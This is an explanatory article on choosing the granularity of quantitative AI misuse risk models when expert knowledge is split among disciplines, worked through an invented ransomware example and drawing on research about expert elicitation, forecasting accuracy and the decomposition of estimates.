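# Choosing how finely to divide an AI risk model when expertise is divided by discipline

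## What granularity means in a risk model and why expertise limits it

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of the harm an AI system could cause and how likely that harm is. The modeler starts from a hazard, such as a language model's skill at finding weaknesses in software, and traces the pathway, the sequence of events that would have to follow before anyone lost money, health or life. Each event or quantity on the pathway that needs a probability or a value is a node. Granularity is how finely the modeler divides the pathway into nodes. A coarse node covers several steps in one question ("how much will this kind of attack cost next year?"), while a fine node covers one narrow step ("once inside the network, how often does the attacker obtain an administrator's password?").

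The arithmetic doesn't determine the right granularity, and the choice is hard because knowledge of the pathway is divided among experts. A penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their networks, may know little about what a break-in costs, and an insurer who knows the cost may never have seen one happen. They belong to different expert communities, groups that share training, evidence and vocabulary. The modeler can divide the pathway until each node falls within one community's expertise, or keep the nodes broad and ask people who judge across several fields to assess them.

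### Pathways and conditional probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, divides the modeler's work into two jobs. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. According to the paper, neither job is much use alone. A high score on a test of hacking skill measures a hazard but doesn't show who would use the skill, against whom or with what result. And decision-makers can't weigh a scenario without numbers against the benefits of releasing the system.

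Engineers in older industries have several ways to draw a pathway. An event tree starts with one initiating event and branches forward according to whether each safeguard holds or fails. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, in which the probability at each node depends on the nodes that point to it. All three use conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, the probability that a burglar opens the safe is low across all attempted burglaries, but much higher among those in which the burglar reaches the safe.

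For a pathway of *n* steps, all of which must succeed, the rule is

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *n* | steps 1 to *n* − 1),

where the upright bar means "given". The rule is exact, and it does not require the steps to be independent of one another. It does require that everyone answer the conditional question. The burglars who reach the safe are probably better at their trade than burglars in general, and whoever judges the last step has to picture that smaller, more skilled group.

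### Why experts supply the numbers

Ideally, a modeler would fill in the nodes using records of past incidents or tests run under nearly real conditions. Touzet and colleagues judge that for advanced AI the records are missing and the tests are not feasible, which leaves expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine cyber models, including one of ransomware against smaller firms. It reports that public data was thin where the modelers needed it, even though cybercrime is common. Attackers publish little, and only about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and they cannot report attacks they never detected. A modeler estimating the share of attempts that succeed can therefore find some of the successes but hardly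 any of the failures. Published figures for the same statistic also differ widely.

Even complete crime records would not settle how much AI helps attackers, because they describe attackers who used older tools. Uplift studies provide better evidence by comparing how people perform a task with and without an AI system. Uplift is the change in a node's value when the attacker has access to the system. But these studies are expensive and cover only existing systems, and nobody can run a realistic one on a state's best hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer.

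Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore ask the expert to suppose that a particular test task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve and that the attackers have this system, and then to estimate the node's value. The expert does this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. A computer then draws a value for every node from the resulting distributions, combines the draws into a total, and repeats this many times. Calculating the final risk from the answers for separate nodes is called recomposition.

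### Ransomware against small firms

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many groups also steal the data first and threaten to publish it. Suppose a modeler wants to estimate the yearly damage from such attacks on small firms, first without AI and then with it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The coarsest version has a single node, the damage ransomware will do to small firms over the next year. A panel (the group of experts who estimate a given node or set of nodes) puts the damage at $20 million.

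The modeler can also split that node into four factors:

50 groups × 40 attempts per group × 5% success × $200,000 per success = $20 million a year.

That makes 2,000 attempts and 100 successful attacks. Multiplying groups by attempts per group gives attempts, multiplying those by successes per attempt gives successes, and multiplying those by damage per success gives total damage. The total is right as long as everyone means the same thing by "group", "attempt" and "success".

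Murray and colleagues separate the number of groups from the number of attempts per group, even though the total depends only on their product, because AI could affect the two through different mechanisms. It might draw new criminals into the business, and it might let existing ones work faster. Someone asked only for the number of attacks would have to weigh both effects at once.

We can divide the 5% chance of success further. Suppose an attack takes four steps and succeeds when the criminals have stolen and encrypted the firm's important data.

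| Attack step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a foothold in the firm's network | 25% | 25% |
| Obtain administrator rights | 50% | 12.5% |
| Reach the main servers and the backups | 80% | 10% |
| Steal and encrypt the data before anyone stops it | 50% | 5% |

The nodes in the middle column multiply to 5%, so the total stays at $20 million. An expert who misread the question on administrator rights might answer 12.5%, the figure in the right-hand column, which is accurate but answers a different question. That would cut the estimated probability of success to 1.25% and the estimated yearly damage to $5 million.

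The probabilities of steps in a sequence are multiplied, but alternatives combine differently, and splitting a step into alternatives can require a fact that nobody had to consider before. Suppose attackers gain their foothold either through unpatched software, which works 35% of the time, or through a deceptive email, which works 10% of the time. If each attack uses only one route, and 60% of attacks use the software route, the chance of a foothold is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 25%, as in the table. If every attacker tries both routes, and the two succeed or fail independently, it is 35% + 10% − 3.5% = 41.5%. The results differ only because the modeler has assumed different behavior by the attackers, and because that assumption is built into the model's structure, the expert panels may never see it.

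Criminals also buy stolen passwords, so the two routes don't cover every way to gain a foothold. The modeler can account for unlisted causes with a leak term, an extra probability added to the node. If the modeler instead asks a single question about footholds, the expert's answer can already include such causes, provided the expert thinks of them.

To merge, the modeler instead replaces the four steps with one question about success, or the four factors with one question about damage. The expert then combines the steps mentally, or skips them and recalls how often the whole sequence tends to work.

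### Who knows which factor

The four factors can plausibly be divided among the occupations that deal with ransomware. This division is a working assumption, based on what people in each occupation see in their daily work.

Threat-intelligence analysts track criminal groups through their forums, their servers and the sites where they name victims, so they are the natural people to ask about the number of groups and attempts. Penetration testers, whom firms hire to attack their networks, and incident responders, whom firms call after a real attack, are the people to ask about the chance of success. Testers see attempts fail as well as succeed, but they work under contract and without criminal intent. Responders see the work of real criminals, but mostly in attacks that at least partly succeeded. Insurers and loss economists have the evidence on damage, which comes from claims, recovery bills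 and lost trade.

Dividing the model this way creates boundaries, where one panel's answer becomes the condition of another panel's question. The quantity or state that passes across a boundary is the interface variable. Between the testers and the insurers, that variable is "a successful attack". The testers supply its probability, and the insurers have to price the same event. In the example, a successful attack means that data is stolen and encrypted, whether or not the victim pays. An insurer who pictured only the attacks that end in a claim would be pricing a different event.

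This scheme has no separate factor for knowledge of AI. Suppose a new system raises each of the four factors by 20%. The total rises by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, to roughly $41 million. If the damage panel overlooks AI and leaves its figure at $200,000, the total comes to about $35 million. Each panel that overlooks AI leaves out part of the effect the model is meant to measure.

There is some evidence that AI acts on all four factors. Across their nine risk models, Murray and colleagues found that every factor contributed to the uplift and none accounted for most of it. This evidence is weak because language models simulating experts produced the uplift estimates for eight of the nine models, and Murray and colleagues advise against relying on the exact numbers. The reasoning of the nine human experts who discussed the ransomware model is more informative. On the number of groups,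 some argued that the hardest barrier for a newcomer is not technical. The LockBit group, for example, had asked criminals who wanted to use its software for a deposit of one bitcoin. Estimating how far AI lowers that barrier requires knowledge of both the criminal market and what AI can do about it. On whether victims pay, the experts disagreed over whether a system that excels at code would also negotiate well. One argued that newer training methods have weakened the link between technical skill and skill with words. That argument is about how developers train AI systems, but it affects a node that would otherwise be left to people who study ransom payments.

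A modeler can only partly isolate AI in a node of its own. If the question fixes a capability level ("suppose the system can solve this task"), the panels don't have to forecast how good AI will become, but the panel for each node must still judge how such a system would change its own step. Murray and colleagues therefore look for people with expertise in both AI and the risk domain. They describe this combination as rare and suspect that it is rarer still in biology, which they consider further from AI than cybersecurity is.

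### The three candidate structures

The modeler in the ransomware example can therefore choose from three structures. The last column of the table is based on an assumption of five levels of AI capability, and an interval and its best guess together count as one answer.

| Structure | Nodes | Who answers | Answers needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a coarse node | Yearly damage | Generalists or a mixed panel | 5 |
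| Divide along disciplines | Groups, attempts, success, damage | Analysts; testers and responders; insurers and economists | 20 |
| Divide further | Groups, attempts, four attack steps, damage | The same communities, or specialists in single steps | 35 |

A generalist, such as a trained forecaster or a risk analyst, judges across several disciplines. A mixed panel instead brings together specialists from different disciplines, so that the tester and the insurer hear each other before they answer.

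Murray and colleagues give reasons for and against dividing a risk model into finer nodes. A narrow question requires the expert to keep fewer things in mind, and it can match a narrow test of AI capability. A detailed model also shows which step a defender should strengthen and where more research would most reduce the uncertainty. However, it leaves out routes that an expert's overall impression might have covered. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each imagine a different attack, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen. Each added node also requires more work. These reasons rest only on the judgment of people who have built such models.

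Splitting the work among disciplines lets each panel answer from evidence it has worked with, and leaves each panel fewer questions to answer. In the second structure, the insurers answer five and the analysts ten. But the separate panels must agree on definitions, and one panel may know something that should change another's answer. All three panels also need AI knowledge, whereas a single mixed panel could rely on one or two people who have it.

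The modeler can use different granularity for different parts of the pathway. A model can split the chance of success into steps, because testers know the steps. It can leave damage as a single figure, because insurers' records show the total cost of a ransomware attack but often don't show which part of the attack caused it.

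## Finding out who can judge each part of the pathway

The division of the ransomware model among occupations was only a guess. A modeler can check such guesses before fixing the structure by making a table with candidate nodes, both coarse and fine, as rows and expert communities as columns. Each cell records how well that community can judge that node. Doing this early helps because people who have agreed to sit on a panel will usually answer whatever the modeler asks, including questions they know little about.

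### Four tests for a cell

Job titles alone are a poor basis for filling in the table. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) revisit an earlier review of expert judgement that found good performance in six studies and poor performance in nine. They explain the difference by two features of the task. "Ecological validity" is how far a question falls within the expert's daily work and uses familiar units. "Learnability" is how far anyone could improve at the task with the available data and feedback. Experts do well when both are high, but where nobody can learn the task, Wright and colleagues expect novices to do about as well. Their model case is the American weather forecaster, who has plenty of data, states probabilities every day and soon finds out whether it rained.

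For each cell, the modeler can test whether the community has seen outcomes of this kind, gets feedback on its judgments, can state the question in its own terms, and can give reasons that outsiders can check.

The value of feedback is easy to overestimate. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study that Wright and colleagues cite, they were no better calibrated than other people at judging how often certain hands occur. (A person is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The dealers apparently had no reason to keep count. Feedback can also mislead. A waiter who gives poor service to diners he expects to tip badly will get bad tips from them and conclude that he judged them correctly. A security team has a similar problem if it strengthens the machines it expects criminals to attack, because it never learns whether the criminals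 would have got in without the added protection.

In a study designed around the work of life underwriters, who decide on what terms to insure people's lives, students did as well as the underwriters at directly estimating how often various hazards kill people and how deadly each hazard is to those it strikes. The underwriters did better only when they compared hazards in pairs. Wright and colleagues suspect that this is because of how underwriters learn the job. Trainees do well by agreeing with their seniors, and a bad decision may not show for 20 years. So the modeler can't assume that insurers judge risk well just because they work with it every day. An insurer who renews cyber policies each year should learn faster, but it is still worth asking how she finds out that she was wrong.

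The modeler can test whether a community can put the question in its own terms by giving it a draft node to rewrite. Testers might reply that the chance of obtaining administrator rights means little until they know how the firm manages its passwords, in which case the node lacks a condition. Rae and Alexander (2017) argue in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that a specialist's advantage often lies in knowing how the parts of a problem fit together, so a questionnaire that fixes the structure in advance can fail to collect that knowledge. The rewritten question should still have an answer that someone could in principle observe.

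Asking for checkable reasons matters most when panel members disagree. Rae and Alexander report that groups tend to drift toward the majority view on matters of pure judgment, and that a minority is more likely to prevail when it can show why it is right. A colleague can examine a reason like "We had administrator rights within a day in 30 of our last 40 jobs" (an invented figure), but not one like "It's usually easy." This test is the weakest of the four, since people can also defend a wrong answer well.

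### The table for ransomware

The entries below are assumptions about typical members of each community, which a real modeler would replace after talking to a few members of each community. Each entry lists the tests that the community passes for attacks without AI.

| Candidate node | Threat-intelligence analysts | Penetration testers | Incident responders | Insurers and loss economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
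| Number of groups | All but feedback | None | Outcomes | None |
| Attempts per group | Terms | None | None | None |
| Foothold | None | All four | All but feedback | None |
| Administrator rights | None | All four | All but feedback | None |
| Main servers and backups | None | All four | All but feedback | None |
| Stealing and encrypting the data | Outcomes | Terms, reasons | All but feedback | None |
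| Damage per successful attack | None | None | Outcomes | All four |
| Yearly damage to small firms | Outcomes | None | None | Outcomes, terms |

The three steps from foothold to main servers have identical entries, so expertise gives no reason to separate them, though there may be other reasons. The testers could instead answer one question about the chance of reaching the servers and backups, which was 10% in the earlier example. The community best placed to judge changes only at the last step. Testers normally stop at the servers because clients don't want their data encrypted, while responders have seen what happens next. If the modeler divides the chance of success at only one point, the natural place is just before the last step.

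The row for attempts per group is almost empty. Analysts can say what counts as an attempt, but they mostly see the victims that criminals choose to name. Sometimes a row is empty because the table has no column for the people who could fill it. Companies that run email filters and protective software see many blocked attempts, so they might be able to judge the total number of attempts, but they often can't tell which group made them. This is a reason to merge the number of groups with the attempts per group, although doing so would lose the distinction that Murray and colleagues wanted between AI bringing in new criminals and AI speeding up existing ones.

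The modeler then has to fill in the table again for attackers who have a given AI system. If criminals don't yet have that system, nobody has seen outcomes with it or had feedback. The testers' entry therefore goes from "all four" to just terms and reasons, and the insurers' entry shrinks in the same way. The table also needs a column for people who evaluate AI systems, who have seen what a system does on test tasks but not what criminals do with it.

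### How far expertise reaches

Wright and colleagues trace the long-held belief that experts judge risks more accurately than the public to a single study from 1985, in which 15 experts and three groups of laypeople rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with yearly deaths (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. But participants were asked to rate "risk", and laypeople may have taken that to mean something other than deaths, such as how far a person can control the danger. The list also included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. Rae and Alexander point out that the experts included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist, so most of them must have been outside their field on most of the list. None of the other studies that Wright and colleagues reviewed measured which group was more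 accurate.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, tested this directly in the research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), on subjects from the growth of emerging markets to the risk of war between states. The project ran for almost 20 years. Participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. A typical question, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Specialists were no more accurate inside their own fields than outside them. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, objects to the common summary that experts are terrible forecasters. Other people did worse than the experts, though simple algorithms did better.

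*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper based on the same project, says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. It scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully check until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. One plausible reason is that a weapons program has technical stages that a specialist can follow, whereas borders move for many different reasons. If that's right, the modeler should expect expertise to help more with judging an attack step than with predicting how many people will turn to crime.

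*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found that experts' ratings of themselves and one another were a poor guide to accuracy. The study ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as epidemiology, quarantine and frog biology. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then scored themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers and answered again. People's scores for themselves agreed closely with their peers' scores for them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94. Correlations between a person's standing and the size of their errors ran from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative figure means that people of higher standing came closer to the truth.

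None of those correlations was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants and nine of the twelve correlations were negative, so a modest link between standing and accuracy could well exist. It would still be too weak to identify the best judge in a room, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing can do that. The study also compares people of higher and lower standing in broadly the same field, so a modeler can't use it to predict how a frog biologist would do on epidemiology.

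It does rule out filling in the table by asking each community whether its members feel competent. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock named serious overconfidence as his major finding about political experts. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that choosing experts by credentials can shut out knowledgeable people, and they recommend recruiting for variety in knowledge, age and experience. They report that 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable average, and that one outlier can sway a smaller group. Three separate panels would therefore need at least 15 people, which may be more than a modeler can find.

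### What generalists achieve

A modeler who can't staff the panels may turn to generalists. The best evidence on them comes from contests in which they answer the same questions as specialists. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, who were either domain experts or superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those, superforecasters and experts working in their own domains were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant.

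Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the modeler would have gained by choosing the better group.

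Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three written tests of AI ability, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

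The AI experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI questions may partly reflect a general optimism among specialists about their own technology. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

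The Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this was five problems out of fifteen. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed in that survey, the experts usually expected more progress.

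By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than experts on at least one question. METR measures AI systems by the length of software task they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median dates for 80% success on eight-hour tasks as 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. For the end of 2026, the two groups forecast almost the same figure, 3.5 and 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the year-end forecasts. Superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance by about twice as much as experts since the previous summer, though from a lower starting point.

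These are fairly quick judgments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median time spent on a whole survey was 44 minutes. A modeler who asks generalists about the yearly damage from ransomware could give them more time and the specialists' evidence. Even then, the generalists' record doesn't show that they can judge remote harms. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so it gave no basis for choosing whose estimates to believe.

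### Forecasting skill and knowledge of a mechanism

Someone can be good at forecasting ransomware without knowing how a break-in works. Rae and Alexander distinguish three advantages a forecaster might have: private information, knowledge of the causes, and general skill at projecting from the past. An insurer has private information in her claims files. A tester knows why a foothold leads to administrator rights on some networks but not others. A superforecaster might find five years of reported attacks and ask how often such trends continue.

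Claims files and trends help as long as the future resembles the past. When a new AI system changes how attacks work, knowledge of the causes is most likely to remain useful. Rae and Alexander think expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, but only for local, well-understood causal mechanisms. A single attack step on a familiar kind of network nearly fits that description, unlike the number of people who will take up crime.

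The evidence for general forecasting skill is good but narrow. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters predicted which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Rae and Alexander object that the questions concerned events in the news, so the winners may have just known more about current affairs. Some of the accuracy also comes from how the forecasts are combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of forecasting contests, at one point replaced the word "superforecasters" with a reference to their project's best aggregation method.

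AI systems may now be able to substitute for human generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026, although the comparison extrapolated from human forecasts made in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test about a year earlier in which AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions. This matters for a risk model because every node after the first step of a pathway requires a conditional forecast. The systems have improved since then, but no published score yet shows by how much on conditional questions.

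Skill with probabilities and knowledge of the subject can also come from different people. A tester may understand a step well but give a badly calibrated probability for it. The modeler could ask her about the mechanism and the cases she has seen, then have a trained forecaster help her turn them into a probability. If the table has a column for generalists, it should therefore show their track record on similar questions separately from the four tests.

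### When the table gives no clear answer

Two communities may both say they can judge the same node, as testers and responders could with the last attack step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers put the chance of stealing and encrypting the data at 35% and responders put it at 65%. With everything else as before, yearly damage is $14 million using the testers' figure and $26 million using the responders'. The modeler should first ask which attacks each group had in mind, since the responders may have considered only those that nobody noticed in time.

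If both groups meant the same event, Burgman and colleagues would have them answer test questions that resemble the real one and have known answers, such as questions from past cases or unpublished data. Specialists in elicitation disagree about how well scores on these tests predict accuracy on the real question. Critics say the scores favor people who handle probabilities well over people who know the subject. If the scores don't separate the groups, averaging is a safe choice. The average of the two answers is never further from the truth than the two answers are on average, and it is closer if one group is too low and the other too high. Here the average is 50%, which brings the total back to $20 million.

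Some nodes require knowledge from two communities together, and averaging their separate answers doesn't help. One example is the chance that an attacker obtains administrator rights, given an AI system that can solve some difficult test task. AI evaluators know how the system behaves on the task, and testers know what the step requires of an attacker. If asked separately, each group would have to guess what the other knows, and the average would combine two partly informed guesses. In the table, such a node appears as a row in which two communities pass different tests and neither passes enough. Judging it requires people who know both subjects, or a mixed panel.

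Some evidence suggests that discussion helps. Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, though the participants came from neighboring fields and were estimating facts that somebody already knew. Rae and Alexander add conditions from research on groups: members need a chance to learn whom they can trust, they should exchange information as well as numbers, someone must make sure that minority views come out, and everyone should be able to revise their answer privately afterward.

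Sometimes no community can judge a node. One example is how many people who commit no crimes today would take up ransomware if AI made it easy. Ransomware analysts know the existing groups, and criminologists know how other criminal trades recruit, but neither has seen this happen. In such cases, Wright and colleagues expect experts to do about as badly as anyone else, and the person building the model can at most ensure that the experts' probabilities are consistent with one another. They give the example of British politicians in the early 1990s, who used selected expert predictions about "mad cow disease" to reassure the public. Later deaths showed how poor those predictions had been.

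The nearest available panel will probably produce a number anyway. The panel may even give a narrow range, because experts who go beyond their evidence tend to give tighter intervals than laypeople without being more accurate. Once that number is multiplied by the others, readers can't tell from the total that one factor was a guess. The modeler should therefore keep the empty row in the published table, however they finally handle the node.

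## When splitting a node makes the estimate better

Splitting a node improves the estimate only if the errors in the answers about its parts combine to less than the error in a single answer about the whole. Every answer contains some error, and these errors carry into the recombined estimate. So even when the modeler knows which communities can judge which nodes, asking the finest questions they can answer may not give the best estimate.

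### How errors combine in a product

Suppose a modeler estimates the yearly damage from ransomware by multiplying several factors, with different panels estimating different factors. If one panel's estimate is twice the true value and another's is half, the errors cancel. If both are twice the true value, the product is four times too high. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a log scale the error in the product is the sum of the errors in the factors.

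The variance of a set of errors is their average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For the sum of *n* errors,

variance of total = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ² + 2 × (sum of ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over every pair of nodes *i* and *j*),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the log error at node *i*, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors at nodes *i* and *j*. The terms for the pairs are covariances. They are positive when overestimates at one node tend to go with overestimates at the other. If every node has the same σ and every pair the same ρ, the formula shortens to *n*σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

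In this invented example, panels that estimate yearly damage directly make errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 on the natural log scale, which is a variance of 1.44. A typical estimate is therefore off by a factor of about 3.3 (*e* to the power 1.2). If the true damage is $20 million, about two-thirds of such panels would answer between $6 million and $66 million. The modeler then splits the question into easier nodes, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical estimate for a node is off by a factor of 1.65.

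| Correlation between errors | Variance with three nodes | Typical miss | Variance with six nodes | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 1.50 | 3.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 3.0 times | 3.75 | 6.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.4 times | 5.25 | 9.9 times |

With three nodes, the split beats the direct estimate until the correlation reaches about 0.46, where 0.75 × (1 + 2ρ) equals 1.44. With six nodes of the same quality, the split is worse than the direct estimate even when the errors are independent. Finer questions are supposed to be easier, so the six nodes might have smaller errors than the three. But at a correlation of 0.3, each of the six would need a standard deviation below 0.31 to beat the direct estimate. That means a typical error of no more than about 36%, which few experts on crime could promise.

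Errors can be correlated because one person answers every question with the same optimism, or because separate panels misjudge a cause that affects several nodes. Asking different communities should remove the first source of correlation but not the second.

Recruiting more experts for each panel averages out scatter but does not reduce a bias that all the panels share. If every panel overestimates by a factor of 1.2, the product of six nodes' estimates is too high by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about 3.

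Errors in probability estimates can also be lopsided. An expert can't overestimate a 95% step by much, because the answer can't exceed 100%, but she can easily underestimate it. If a pathway has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the whole pathway succeeds about 60% of the time. Experts who cautiously say 85% at every step would lower that estimate to about 20%. Each answer looks reasonable, and a panel that sees only its own step wouldn't notice the combined error.

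### Weighted averages behave differently

A modeler can also split a question by circumstances. In the earlier ransomware example, the 25% chance of a foothold was an average of 35% for unpatched software and 10% for deceptive email, weighted 60 to 40. Averaging shrinks random errors. If each of the two chances is typically off by ten percentage points, independently, the average is typically off by about seven. A ten-point mistake in the share of attackers using each route moves the result by only 2.5 points.

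Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, gave the theory for random error of this kind. They treated a person's probability judgment as a noisy measurement. They derived an expression for the error in the recomposed probability from the characteristics of the component answers, and compared it with the error of asking directly. Because the theory covers only noise, a modeler can't use it to predict how a shared bias will behave.

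Kleinmuntz later tested the idea with Fennema and Peecher in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event. The students took the questionnaire more than once, which showed how much their answers varied. The combined conditional answers were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones. Averaging reduced the random error and also moved the estimates away from probabilities that were too close to 0% or 100%.

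Distinguishing more circumstances doesn't always improve the estimate. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticizes earlier analyses for assuming that the quality of the component answers stays the same however many circumstances the forecaster distinguishes, which is mathematically impossible for some of the quantities involved. When the paper lets quality change with the number of circumstances, splitting can be never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or worthwhile only near a best number, depending on the case. A modeler may improve an estimate by separating attacks through unpatched software from attacks through email, then lose that improvement by dividing the email attacks into eight varieties that nobody can tell apart.

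### Experiments on multiplied estimates

Most pathways are chains, and for chains the evidence is less favorable. The most detailed study is MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They suspected that splitting helps mainly with quantities that are both uncertain and very large, because people have little feel for such numbers. Their example is a misprint in an earlier paper Armstrong co-wrote, which gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

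MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or in parts. The table shows the typical error as a factor, where 1 means a perfect estimate and 2 means twice or half the true value.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error when asked directly | Error when split |
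|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the country, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
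| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, though only three of those gains were statistically significant on their own. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small quantities, and made the one for Argentine immigrants much worse. MacGregor and Armstrong report a median gain of roughly 20-fold for large quantities, but they calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median gain of about fourfold.

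Splitting a question can make the estimate worse, as it did for the immigration question. One of the parts was the population of the United States, which participants typically misjudged by a factor of about two. They also disagreed about each part as much as about the total. The split had replaced one moderately hard question with several that were no easier. A modeler could easily have improved the estimate by looking up the population, and can do the same for any node with a known value.

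The same pattern appears in two older studies that MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed. For six large and uncertain quantities in a 1988 study, splitting cut the typical error factor from 99.3 to 3.0. For three such quantities in a 1975 study, it cut the factor from 18.0 to 5.7. But the 1988 study also included five smaller quantities that people roughly agreed on, and for those splitting raised the factor from 1.8 to 2.3. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than the new experiment because MacGregor and Armstrong chose the dividing lines after seeing the old data.

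They also report that Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found splitting more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

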